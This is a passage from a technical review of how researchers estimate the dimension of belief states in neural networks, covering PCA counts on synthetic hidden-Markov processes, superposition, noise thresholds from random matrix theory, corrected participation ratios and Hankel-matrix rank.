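Shai and colleagues held the sub-token sequences of four parts fixed and varied the fifth to see which directions belong to it. They subtracted the average activation within each setting to remove the contribution of the four fixed parts, then pooled the results over many settings and applied PCA. They repeated this "vary-one" analysis for each part. A perfectly factored representation would need two directions per part, or ten in total. At the 95% threshold, the five counts summed to 14, and all five datasets together needed 12.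 The two Bloch Walks needed four directions each, which leaves six for the three Mess3 processes. The Bloch Walks may need more because the identity of the latest sub-token varies in three directions, while the belief varies in two.

Before training, each part alone needed about as many directions as all the parts together, so the parts shared nearly all their directions. The gap between 14 and 12 means little sharing remained after training. This comparison does not show that the subspaces are perpendicular, because dimensions also add up when subspaces meet at a narrow angle. The researchers measured the angles separately, using an overlap score that is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. During training, this score fell markedly for all ten pairs of parts, but only in the first two directions of each part.

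Nobody can run the vary-one analysis on a language model trained on text, because it requires changing one hidden part of the data-generating process while holding the others fixed.

### Noisy tokens and wider recurrent networks

In another set of runs, Shai and colleagues gave each token a probability $\varepsilon$ of being replaced by a random one, and tried eight noise levels from 0 to 0.5. As with the two copies of the two-state process, the noise correlates the beliefs about the parts, so a factored representation loses information.

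At every noise level, the 95% count first dropped to about ten within hundreds of training steps, then grew as training continued, with larger growth at higher noise. Up to $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the final spectrum differed only slightly from the noiseless one. From 0.1 upwards, the variance spread over noticeably more directions, though even at 0.5 the spectrum looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

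Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias toward factored representations, which only sustained pressure to reduce prediction loss overcomes. The number of dimensions therefore depends on when in training it is measured, even with the same architecture and data, and the early number is too small for the best possible predictor. The correlations between parts are also weak compared with the beliefs themselves, so a network could represent some of them in the 5% of variance that the threshold excludes while the count stayed at ten.

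The researchers repeated the noiseless experiment with recurrent networks, which pass their state on to the next step, unlike the last layer of a transformer. In a plain recurrent network with a width of 32, ten directions accounted for 95% of the variance, as the theory predicts. With a width of 64, the curve of accumulated variance became smoother and the count rose to about 16. An LSTM showed the same smoothing at a width of 32. Linear maps recovered the beliefs about all five parts from every network.

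The process was the same for every network, so the six extra directions can't reflect a larger state in the data. A smooth spectrum has no clear cutoff, so the count depends largely on where the threshold is set. A plain recurrent network of width 256 had enough room for the full joint beliefs, but its spectrum was still much closer to the factored prediction. In these networks, PCA could therefore distinguish roughly 10 directions from 135, but not 10 from 16.

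### Telephone networks and hidden symbols

*Beliefs in feedback* tests the factored count on processes whose parts influence one another in a loop. In its "telephone" networks, agents form a ring and each one passes its output to the next. Each agent is a variant of Mess3 whose settings depend on the symbol it receives. An observer has to track nine combinations of an agent's three hidden states and three possible outputs. Their probabilities sum to one, so beliefs about one agent vary in up to eight directions. For $N$ agents, a factored representation varies in up to $8N$ directions and a joint one in up to $9^N - 1$.

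The researchers trained transformers on rings of two to five agents, five networks for each size. They compared the residual stream after the last layer with the exact beliefs, using the same thresholds for both. For three or more agents, the networks' counts matched those of the factored beliefs to within one direction, at both 80% and 95% of the variance. At 95%, the joint beliefs needed 19, 52 and 124 directions for three, four and five agents, between 2.5 and 11 times as many. With three agents, the counts barely changed when the researchers varied the residual stream's width from 60 to 240.

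This is a close match, but the matched number is well below the factored dimension. The ratios imply that the networks needed about 8 directions for three agents and 11 for five, whereas the factored dimensions are 24 and 40. The true beliefs vary only slightly in most of their directions, so the 95% rule discards those directions in both the beliefs and the activations. Without the true beliefs for comparison, a researcher could not tell from a count of 8 that the factored dimension was 24.

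With five agents built from a simpler two-state process, the activations needed even fewer directions than the factored beliefs. *Beliefs in feedback* attributes this to the beliefs occupying only a thin part of the space available to them. That may not fully explain the difference, because the researchers computed the factored curve from the beliefs that occur, which lie in the same thin part. The network could also be stretching a few belief directions more than others, which would concentrate the variance of its activations in those directions.

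A second experiment in the same paper shows a more serious problem with PCA. Two agents, each with five hidden states, exchange symbols. An observer who sees both symbols can keep separate beliefs about the two agents, and eight directions capture 95% of the variance in these beliefs. Hiding one agent's symbols, which the paper calls coarse-graining, correlates the beliefs, because the observer no longer knows what input the other agent received. Capturing 95% of the variance then takes about 22 directions, even though the observer gets less information.

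The researchers drew five random versions of this process. For each version, they trained one transformer on both symbols and one on each symbol alone. All fifteen transformers came very close to the lowest achievable loss. The table gives the number of directions that account for 95% of the variance in the last layer's activations.

| Version of the process | Both symbols | Only symbol x | Only symbol y |
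|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32 | 24 |
| 2 | 21 | 42 | 27 |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 25 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 23 |
| 5 | 20 | 27 | 34 |
| Average | 16 | 28 | 27 |
| Exact beliefs | 8 | 20–22 | 18–22 |

Models that saw both symbols needed 16 directions on average, while those with a symbol hidden needed 27. Within each version of the process, hiding a symbol always raised the count, so PCA correctly showed an increase in all ten comparisons.

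The individual counts are much less reliable. The model trained on both symbols of version 2 needed 21 directions for beliefs that need 8. The model that saw only symbol x of version 4 needed 12 for beliefs that need at least 20. Comparing these two counts alone would wrongly suggest that the first model tracks the larger state. The effect also disappears at the 80% threshold, where the three averages are 5.8, 6.4 and 6.2 and hiding a symbol sometimes lowers the count. These results support using PCA to compare closely matched models at a threshold high enough to include the relevant directions, but they don't support treating a single count as the size of a latent state.

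### Networks that sort requests

Human-written text provides no exact beliefs to compare with, but a classification task suggests how many dimensions to expect. Earlier work on recurrent networks had found that sorting text into $N$ classes takes $N - 1$ dimensions, one for each independent quantity of evidence. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, tested this on a network that had to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather, so the predicted number of dimensions was six.

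With 20 hidden units, four directions accounted for 95% of the variance in a plain recurrent network and in a GRU, while an LSTM required five. Across ten training runs per configuration, the typical count was often below six and varied with the kind of network, the size of its word vectors and the number of hidden units. The number of classes was therefore only one of several influences on the count.

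A count below six may be correct. A network needs six directions to express every possible set of probabilities for seven classes, but fewer to pick the right class. For example, seven score vectors could be evenly spaced around a circle, and each class would still have the highest score in its own sector. Alternatively, the networks may have used more directions that fell within the discarded 5%. The threshold can't distinguish these two explanations.

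A GRU needed nine directions on airline requests with 16 intents, fewer than the predicted 15. Nearly three quarters of the requests share a single intent, and the network failed completely on some of the rare intents, so the low count may partly reflect distinctions the network never learned. Even when a network learns a rare distinction, PCA gives it little weight because few contexts vary along its direction.

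### Why the count can be too high

A curved set spans more directions than it has dimensions. Suppose a network stores one number, an angle $\theta$ spread evenly around a circle, in the ten coordinates $\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta, \dots, \cos 5\theta, \sin 5\theta$. Each coordinate has a variance of one half, and no two are correlated, so their covariance matrix has ten equal eigenvalues. The 95% threshold, the participation ratio and the effective rank all equal ten. Five independent parts, each with two uncorrelated directions of variance one half, would give the same eigenvalues.

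Ten overcounts the intrinsic dimension, which is one. But if the probabilities of future tokens depend linearly on all ten coordinates, the linear dimension is ten.

Information that a model stores but doesn't use raises the count under any definition of the latent state. For example, in the coarse-graining experiment's models that saw only one symbol, the output layer assigned scores to three tokens and a start marker. These four scores can depend on at most four directions in the activation, apart from its overall size, which a normalisation step uses to rescale it. Yet it took between 12 and 42 directions to account for 95% of the variance in the last layer. Most of these could have almost no effect on the predictions from that point on, and they were presumably intermediate results that earlier layers had added to the stream.

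Unused information can also displace the information that matters. In the earlier example, a network stores a belief along one direction and an unused position along another. If the belief has a variance of 1 and the position a variance of 30, the position accounts for 96.8% of the total, so the 95% threshold counts one direction. That is the correct size of the latent state, but PCA has kept the position and dropped the belief. Testing whether a direction matters requires changing the activations along it and observing the predictions.

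### Why the count can be too low

PCA ranks directions by variance, which is a poor guide to importance. If an activation moves by 0.1 along some direction and the output layer multiplies that movement by 50, a token's log-odds shift by 5 and its odds change by a factor of about 150. That direction could still have far less variance than directions that have no effect on the output.

A trained network's output can depend on directions that account for little of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small feedforward network trained to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network learned both perfectly, and its final layer read both out in the same way. But in the layer before that, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The first few principal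 components would have shown clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no sign of the hard one. This gap arises partly because features that a network learns first tend to take up more of the variance. It narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen et al., 2024) describes the original experiments. The hard feature appeared in the third principal component when there was one easy feature, and in the fourth when there were two. Adding more easy features pushed it into later components. The paper also reports similar biases in transformers. A language model tracks many simple things, so by the same logic a subtle part of its state could appear only in a much later component.

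*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds two objections to PCA. Much of the information of interest matters only in some contexts, and overall variance can't capture this. PCA's directions must also be perpendicular, but the features a network represents may overlap. In recent benchmarks the review cites, PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts in activations and at steering a model's behaviour.

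The method's most basic limit is that it can never count more directions than the activations have coordinates. Networks can represent more features than that through superposition, in which features share dimensions with some interference between them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a toy model with five features in two neurons.

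For example, the five features can be represented by vectors of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. If exactly one feature is active at a time, each feature can be read off by projecting the activation onto its vector, subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero. The active feature gives $1 - 0.31 = 0.69$. Its neighbours have a projection of $\cos 72° \approx 0.309$, so they give zero, as do the two vectors on the far side. This readout identifies the active feature without error, but PCA finds two equal eigenvalues and every rule returns two.

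If the five features are the hidden states of a process, and each past makes one of them certain, the linear dimension can be as high as five, in which case the beliefs vary in four directions. The network has packed them into two, which works only because it never has to represent a mixture. The midpoint of the first and third vectors is a short vector that points in the same direction as the second, so a network that had to represent uncertainty between two states could not use this code. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active together better than it suits graded beliefs such as those in Mess3.

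Bereska and colleagues estimate the number of features in superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They compute each dictionary element's share of the total activity, then take the exponential of the entropy of those shares, as in the effective rank. Because the dictionary can have more elements than the activations have coordinates, the estimate can exceed the width of the layer. In toy models with known features, the estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. But it counts features rather than dimensions, so it should be near five for the pentagon, even though two coordinates determine the whole activation.

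*Beliefs in feedback* treats its PCA counts as a bound on the part of the belief that a linear map can read. The telephone networks could hold more information in superposition without changing those counts.

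## How noise and small samples distort the count

A trained network is usually deterministic, meaning that it computes the same activation every time it reads the same context. Even then, several sources of noise in the activations can produce the small eigenvalues that inflate some counts.

### Sources of noise

Researchers compute the covariance from a sample of the contexts a network could read. Coordinates that are uncorrelated across all contexts will be slightly correlated in any sample by chance. This error occurs even if every recorded activation is exact, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

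Some methods use sequence probabilities instead of activations, and researchers often estimate those probabilities by counting. If a string has probability 0.01 and they generate 10,000 sequences, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.001, a tenth of the probability. Next-token probabilities avoid this problem because a language model outputs them directly.

Imperfect training also affects the count. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a small language model eight times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The participation ratio of the token representations in the early layers was between 98 and 107 in the five runs that converged to a similar quality, and between 30 and 46 in the three that failed to converge. A network's training errors are fixed features of its activations, so running the network again does not reveal them.

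Activations also contain information unrelated to the latent state, such as the position in the sequence. This information is perfectly repeatable and counts as noise only because the aim is to count latent states.

Noise in the data can change the number being estimated, whereas the errors above affect only the estimate. When Shai and colleagues replaced tokens at random, the ideal predictor needed more dimensions, so a higher count was correct.

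### A little noise gives full rank

Let $A$ be the activation matrix without noise and $E$ the matrix of errors. Even if $A$ has low rank, tiny random errors generally give $A + E$ full rank because they break the exact linear relations between the columns of $A$.

The singular values are much more stable. By a bound due to Hermann Weyl, none of them moves by more than the largest singular value of the noise:

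$$|\sigma_i(A+E) - \sigma_i(A)| \le \sigma_1(E).$$

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that $\sigma_i$ of a matrix is its distance from the nearest matrix of rank $i-1$ or less, where distance is the largest singular value of the difference. The nearest such matrix to $A$ is at distance $\sigma_i(A)$ from $A$, so it is at most $\sigma_i(A) + \sigma_1(E)$ from $A+E$. The noise $E$ therefore can't raise $\sigma_i$ by more than $\sigma_1(E)$. Swapping $A$ and $A+E$ in this argument shows that the noise can't lower $\sigma_i$ by more than that either.

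Suppose a network with 512 coordinates stores the belief of the two-state process along one direction, with a variance of 1. Over 2,000 contexts, that direction has a singular value of about $\sqrt{2000} \approx 44.7$. If every coordinate also has independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest singular value of the error matrix is about $0.01 \times (\sqrt{2000} + \sqrt{512}) \approx 0.67$. The belief's singular value therefore stays between 44.0 and 45.4, while the other 511 singular values rise from zero to at most 0.67. The errors raise the rank to 512, but counting only the singular values above a threshold anywhere between 0.67 and 44.0 gives the correct answer of one.

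Any singular value of $A+E$ above $\sigma_1(E)$ must come from a nonzero singular value of $A$, so counting these values gives a lower bound on the true rank. The bound is useful when the noise is small and its size is known. It is too loose when the noise is as large as the signal, because it allows for worst-case noise.

### The noise edge and weak directions

Random noise is rarely arranged in the worst way, and random matrix theory, which studies the spectra of large matrices with random entries, gives much sharper limits. Take $p = 512$ coordinates and $n = 2{,}000$ independent contexts, and let every coordinate contain only independent noise with a variance of 1. Every eigenvalue of the true covariance is then exactly 1. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance are not, because PCA looks for the direction along which this particular sample happens to vary most. As $p$ and $n$ grow in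 a fixed ratio $\gamma = p/n \le 1$, the Marchenko–Pastur law says that the sample eigenvalues spread over the range from

$$(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2 \quad\text{to}\quad (1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2.$$

Here $\gamma = 0.256$, so the eigenvalues run from about 0.24 to the noise edge at 2.27. The largest is more than nine times the smallest, although the noise has no preferred direction. *Mathematics of Data Science* plots such a spectrum for 500 coordinates and 1,000 samples and warns that its slope could lead someone to see low-dimensional structure in pure noise.

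Now give one direction some extra variance $\beta$, so that its true variance is $1 + \beta$. For large matrices, the largest sample eigenvalue approaches

$$\begin{cases} (1+\beta)\left(1 + \dfrac{\gamma}{\beta}\right) & \text{if } \beta > \sqrt{\gamma}, \\[2mm] (1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2 & \text{if } \beta \le \sqrt{\gamma}. \end{cases}$$

The threshold in the example is $\sqrt{0.256} \approx 0.51$. We cannot use the largest eigenvalue to tell a direction with less extra variance than this from noise, because that eigenvalue sits at the edge whether or not the direction exists. Sakuma and Valeau (2026) write in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* that, below the threshold, the eigenvalue carries no information about the size of the signal.

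Above the threshold, PCA can detect the direction, but it overestimates the variance and estimates the direction inaccurately. With $\beta = 1$, the true variance is 2 but the sample eigenvalue is about 2.51, and the squared correlation between the estimated and true directions is only about 0.59. The count can therefore be correct even when the estimated direction is poor, which matters if researchers later want to change the activations along it.

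Weyl's bound guarantees that a direction stands out from the noise only if its singular value is twice that of the noise, which here means a variance of about 9. The random-matrix threshold is about eighteen times lower, but it requires strong assumptions about the noise, whereas Weyl's bound holds for any errors.

The threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of contexts. Detecting an extra variance of 0.1 in 512 coordinates takes more than $512 / 0.1^2 = 51{,}200$ independent contexts. Sakuma and Valeau note that the threshold disappears when the number of contexts, $n$, grows much faster than the number of coordinates, $p$, and each sample eigenvalue then approaches the true one. Running a small network on more contexts takes little compute, so researchers can usually deal with this kind of error. But more contexts also make the measurement of unrelated information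 more precise, and a direction that stores the position eventually stands out as clearly as one that stores a belief.

### Parallel analysis and the Gavish–Donoho cut

Researchers seldom know the size of the noise in advance. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, estimates it from the data. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes a common version that shuffles the entries of each column of the data matrix separately. This keeps the variance of every coordinate but destroys the correlations between coordinates. After, say, nineteen shuffles, the method compares the largest singular value of the real matrix with the largest one from each shuffled copy. If the real value is higher than all nineteen, the method counts one direction and moves on to the second singular value. It stops at the first singular value that fails this test. If the coordinates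 are unrelated, the largest real value has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding all nineteen shuffled values.

Dobriban and Owen report that parallel analysis did well compared with other methods, and that its errors were mostly overestimates. It can also miss directions, which they call shadowing. Suppose one strong factor adds a variance of 9 to every coordinate in the 512-coordinate example. Each shuffled column then has a variance of 10, and the noise edge in the shuffled copies rises from 2.27 to 22.7. A second direction with a sample eigenvalue of 10 would be far above the real noise, but parallel analysis would reject it because it is below 22.7. Dobriban and Owen propose estimating the strong factor, subtracting it, and testing what remains. This lowers the threshold for the next direction, but on a dataset of human genetic variation they thought it selected too many directions. They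 got a more plausible count by also requiring that each direction be strong enough to estimate well.

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, derived a threshold for discarding small singular values when a matrix is low rank plus independent noise of equal variance. For an $n \times n$ matrix with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the threshold is $(4/\sqrt{3})\sqrt{n}\,\sigma \approx 2.31\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is unknown, the threshold is 2.858 times the median singular value. Both constants are different for non-square matrices.

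This cut minimises the error in reconstructing the noiseless matrix, not the error in estimating its rank. Noise can distort a weak but real direction so much that including it makes the reconstruction worse. Gavish and Donoho give an example of a 100-by-100 matrix with two true directions. In units of $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$, the expected singular values after adding noise are about 2.29 and 2.90. Both are above the noise edge of 2, but 2.29 is just below the cut, so the rule would typically count one direction instead of two. For 512 coordinates and 2,000 contexts, the formula puts the cut at an eigenvalue of about 3.11. The rule would then drop directions with an extra variance between 0.51 and about 1.71, even though they would be detectable.

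### Why activations break these rules

Both methods assume that the rows of the matrix are independent, but activations along a text are not, because neighbouring positions share nearly all of their context. In an extreme case, 2,000 positions might yield only 200 different activations, each repeated ten times. The effective ratio $p/n$ is then $512/200 = 2.56$ instead of 0.256, and the noise edge is $(1+1.6)^2 = 6.76$ instead of 2.27. Someone who used the lower edge would count roughly a hundred directions in pure noise. Parallel analysis has the same problem, because shuffling each column separately scatters the repeats and makes the shuffled copies look like 2,000 independent contexts. Taking one position from each text avoids the problem but requires running many more texts.

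The noise also varies across coordinates. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reports that a single coordinate holds 32% of the variance in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, and 59% in that of Qwen2.5-7B. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance raised Qwen's participation ratio at one set of positions from 1.0 to 39. Theory gives no simple correction for such differences. *BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model* (2026), which studies a related kind of random matrix, finds that unequal noise variances usually make a weak signal harder to detect but can sometimes make it easier.

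Parallel analysis allows for unequal variances, but only along the coordinates in which the data are written, and those coordinates have no special significance in the residual stream. Suppose we rotate the activations so that the principal components become the coordinates. The columns are then uncorrelated, and the largest singular value is the length of the longest column. Shuffling that column doesn't change its length, so the largest singular value of a shuffled copy can't be smaller. Parallel analysis therefore finds no directions, even though the model and its spectrum are unchanged. A coordinate with very large variance in the original basis could cause a similar failure at the first step.

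A deeper problem is that none of these tests can distinguish latent states from other structure. They detect structure that independent noise would not produce, including information about position or spelling that the model does not use. They are best suited to removing sampling error, which leaves most questions about the tail of the spectrum open.

### How few contexts lower the participation ratio

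The participation ratio needs no cutoff, but small samples bias it as well. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* gives a simple law for a matrix with $P$ contexts and $Q$ coordinates:

$$\frac{1}{\text{observed}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{true}}.$$

With 200 contexts, 100 coordinates and a true ratio of 50, the reciprocals sum to $0.005 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.035$, so the observed ratio is only about $1/0.035 \approx 29$. The law assumes that the data are centred, that all rows have similar lengths, that all columns do too, and that the number of contexts, the number of coordinates and the true ratio are all large.

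To see where the term $1/P$ comes from, scale the rows to length 1 and let $K_{ij}$ be the inner product of rows $i$ and $j$. The participation ratio then satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2,$$

which is the average squared similarity over all pairs of rows. If activations spread evenly over $d$ directions, two different rows have an average squared similarity of $1/d$, as they should. But the sum also compares each row with itself. Each of these $P$ comparisons contributes exactly 1, and together they add $P/P^2 = 1/P$ whatever the true dimension is. Comparing columns with themselves adds $1/Q$ in the same way.

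The correction by Chun and colleagues leaves out the self-comparisons, so every average runs only over distinct rows and distinct columns. Centring the data complicates the formula, giving terms that involve up to four different rows. A small bias remains because the estimate is a ratio of two estimated quantities. In simulations with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, while the uncorrected one was far too low. Noise made up only about 0.4% of the variance in these simulations, so they are good evidence that the method corrects for sampling but little evidence about how it handles noise.

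Researchers can record every coordinate of an artificial network, so only the contexts are a sample. Chun and colleagues confirmed this on a Llama 3 model with 4,096 activation coordinates, using the activation at the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Correcting only for the sampling of sentences gave nearly the same result as the full correction, while correcting only for coordinates was no better than no correction. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was much too low in every layer, although it still showed the dimension rising towards the middle layers and then falling. Nobody knows the true value for this model, so the researchers judged the estimates by how little they changed with the number of sentences, which tests for sampling bias but not for unrelated information.

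The bias matters more when the true dimension is large. If the true value is 10, a sample of 100 contexts gives about 9.1 and a sample of 2,000 gives 9.95, so the bias is fairly small for the toy networks trained on Mess3 or the five-part process. It can be substantial in language models. Reblitz-Richardson measured Llama-3.1-8B on 240 texts and found a participation ratio of about 10 at the control token just before the model's answer, and 97 at the last token of the request. If the law held exactly, the corrected values would be about 11 and 164, and the real gap between the two positions would be larger than the raw figures show.

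A centred matrix with $n$ rows has rank at most $n - 1$, so its participation ratio can't exceed $n - 1$ either. Reblitz-Richardson therefore compares each ratio with this ceiling and with the ratio after shuffling the columns. At the control token, the ratios of four models were 4% to 8% of the shuffled values, so the small number of texts doesn't explain the low ratios. Resampling the texts with replacement, a standard way to get error bars, doesn't work well here because the duplicates lower the rank and therefore the estimate.

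### Measuring twice to cancel noise

Noise, by contrast, raises the participation ratio. Suppose ten directions have a variance of 1 each, and errors add a variance of 0.01 to each of 512 coordinates. Even with unlimited contexts, the ratio is about 22 instead of 10, because the small errors add up across many directions.

Researchers can remove this bias if they can measure the same contexts twice with independent errors. The participation ratio depends on products of activations, and an error multiplied by itself is positive on average, so it doesn't cancel. Chun and colleagues therefore take one factor of each product from each measurement, so the product of the two unrelated errors averages to zero. They point out that slow drift in a brain recording affects both measurements, so the correction doesn't remove it.

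Running the same context through a deterministic network twice gives identical activations, errors included, so the second run adds no information. A method that compares two measurements therefore needs something to vary between them, and it treats whatever varies as noise.

To study how a model represents individual tokens, Oskin placed each token at a fixed position in many contexts and averaged the resulting activations. Averaging over a limited number of contexts leaves some error, which inflates the participation ratio. The size of this error can't be assumed, because the variance behind it differed by a factor of seven hundred between training runs. Oskin split the contexts into two halves, averaged each half separately, and computed the covariance between the two sets of averages instead of within one set. Errors that are independent between the halves then drop out in expectation.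 The correction changed the participation ratio by less than one in every run, so this noise did not explain the large difference between the runs that converged and those that failed.

The same split would be wrong for a latent state, because the latent state is part of what varies with the surrounding text. One would instead need pairs of different contexts that should lead to the same belief. The Moon process has such pairs, because everything before the latest *a* is irrelevant. Two contexts that differ only before that point should lead to the same state, and the covariance between their activations would keep what the activations share. For ordinary text, nobody knows which contexts are equivalent.

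### Nearest neighbours and small scales

Noise has a different effect on methods that estimate the intrinsic dimension. TwoNN, a widely used method, compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In $d$ dimensions, the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-d}$. On a line, about half of the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, only about one point in a thousand does. TwoNN finds the value of $d$ that best fits the observed ratios.

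TwoNN uses only the closest neighbours, so it depends on the smallest distances in the data, which noise affects most. Suppose 1,000 activations lie along a line of length 1, about 0.001 apart, and each of their 512 coordinates has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise alone puts any two points about 0.3 apart. Noise in hundreds of directions then mostly determines which points are neighbours, so the estimate is far above the line's true dimension of one. PCA on the same data would show one eigenvalue hundreds of times larger than the rest. Collecting more contexts doesn't help TwoNN, because the points get closer together along the line while the noise stays the same size.

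Chun and colleagues tested this on simulated data with a known local dimension and substantial noise. TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension. They also used two noisy measurements to compute their corrected participation ratio on the points within a small radius of each point. This ratio approached the true dimension as they shrank the radius. Without the corrections, the local ratio was too low because so few points fell within the radius.

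Small-scale structure in a deterministic network's activations is not always noise. The fine detail of the Mess3 fractal is part of the belief, and a method that ignored small distances would miss it. But a transformer also gives slightly different activations to prompts that require the same prediction, and TwoNN cannot distinguish those differences from the detail of a belief.

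## The rank of the matrix that links pasts to futures

Methods that count directions or neighbours among activations can't show whether the model uses what they find. Another approach starts from the probabilities the model gives to sequences instead of from its activations. These probabilities are the entries of the Hankel matrix, whose rank is the linear dimension.

### A table of string probabilities

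Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a sequence begins with the string $x$. The Hankel matrix of $f$ has the entry

$$H[u, v] = f(uv)$$

in row $u$ and column $v$, where $uv$ is the past $u$ followed by the future $v$. Both lists include the empty string, whose probability is 1. The full table is infinite, so researchers work with finite blocks of it.

For the two-state process, take the strings of zero, one and two 1s as both pasts and futures. The probabilities of one, two, three and four 1s in a row are 0.5, 0.346, 0.2498 and 0.1812, so the block is

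$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.346 \\ 0.5 & 0.346 & 0.2498 \\ 0.346 & 0.2498 & 0.1812 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The value 0.346 appears three times because there are three ways to cut the string 11 into a past and a future. The third row equals 0.8 times the second minus 0.054 times the first, so the rank is two. The singular values are about 1.416, 0.111 and 0. Adding longer strings, or strings that contain 0s, never raises the rank above two.

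### Why the rank equals the linear dimension

The proof has two halves, and Li, Rabusseau and Precup (2017), in *Nonlinear Weighted Finite Automata*, set out both in a few lines. In one direction, suppose a generalized HMM of size $d$ produces the probabilities. Write $T^{(u)}$ for the product of the matrices for the tokens in $u$. Then

$$f(uv) = \big(\eta_0 T^{(u)}\big)\big(T^{(v)} \mathbf{1}\big).$$

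The first bracket is a row of $d$ numbers that depends only on the past, and the second is a column of $d$ numbers that depends only on the future. Stacking the rows into a matrix $P$ and the columns into a matrix $S$ gives $H = PS$. Since $P$ has $d$ columns, the rank of $H$ is at most $d$.

Conversely, if the table has rank $r$, then some $r$ pasts $u_1, \dots, u_r$ have linearly independent rows, and every row is a linear combination of these $r$ rows. The $r$ coefficients for a past serve as the state after it. To find how a token $x$ changes the state, we write the row of each extended past $u_i x$ as a combination of the same $r$ rows and store the coefficients as row $i$ of a matrix $A^{(x)}$. This matrix works for every past $u$, because the entry for past $ux$ and future $v$ is also the entry for past $u$ and future $xv$. So the linear relation between the row for $u$ and the rows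 for $u_1, \dots, u_r$ still holds after $x$ is appended to each past.

For the two-state process, we can choose the empty past and the past 1. Adding a 1 to the empty past gives the other chosen past, and adding a 1 to that gives the third row of the block, so

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -0.054 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The starting state is (1, 0), and the final column lists the probabilities of the two chosen pasts, 1 and 0.5. Multiplying the starting state by $A^{(1)}$ three times and then by this column gives 0.2498, the probability of 111. The entry −0.054 can't be a probability, so the model is a generalized HMM. It uses different coordinates from the original HMM but, with a matching matrix for 0, gives every string the same probability.

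The rank equals the size of the smallest generalized HMM. Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974) proved the theorem for any function that assigns numbers to strings. The models in that general version, called weighted automata, use the same matrix products, but the results need not be probabilities.

The factors $P$ and $S$ also show that the rank leaves out information the model stores but doesn't use. *Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata* (Lacroce, Balle and colleagues, 2023) calls a model reachable if the rank of $P$ equals the model's size, observable if the rank of $S$ does, and minimal only if it is both. When the hidden state of the two-state process also records whether the step number is odd or even, $P$ has rank four, but $S$ and the table both have rank two. In a neural network, unused information and the scale of the activations both affect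 PCA but don't change the table.

### A state too faint to see

Suppose the two-state process switches with probability 0.45 instead of 0.2. The probabilities of one to four 1s in a row are then 0.5, 0.266, 0.1418 and 0.0756, and the singular values of the same block are about 1.326, 0.016 and 0. The rank is still two, and it drops to one only when the switching probability is exactly 0.5, which makes the process a series of fair coin flips.

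If we estimate a probability of 0.5 by counting in 1,000 sampled sequences, the standard error is about 0.016, roughly the same as the second singular value. By Weyl's bound, errors of this size can cancel the second singular value and raise the third from zero to a similar size, so we can no longer detect the second state even though it is still there. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the second singular value takes about 100,000 sequences.

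Balle, Quattoni and Carreras (2012, *Local Loss Optimization in Operator Models*) found in simulations that processes were generally harder to learn when their smallest singular value was lower.

We can compute the string probabilities directly from a trained network, up to rounding, so a singular value of 0.016 would be easy to see. But the table also includes the network's training errors, so a small singular value might come from those errors or from a part of the state that has little effect on the probabilities.

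### The spectral algorithm and the choice of strings

The spectral algorithm, which Hsu, Kakade and Zhang introduced for HMMs in 2009, turns the second half of the proof into a practical method. It fills a block $H$ for a chosen set of pasts and futures, and for each token $x$ a shifted block $H_x$ with entries $f(uxv)$. It then computes the singular values of $H$, keeps the $r$ largest, and writes the result as a product $PS$, where each row of $P$ holds $r$ coordinates for one past. Finally it finds the matrix for each token by least squares,

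$$A^{(x)} = P^{+} H_x S^{+},$$

where $^{+}$ marks the pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. Li and colleagues describe this as a factorisation followed by a regression.

Researchers have to choose $r$ themselves, either from the spectrum or by comparing several sizes on held-out data, and the result depends on which strings they put in the table.

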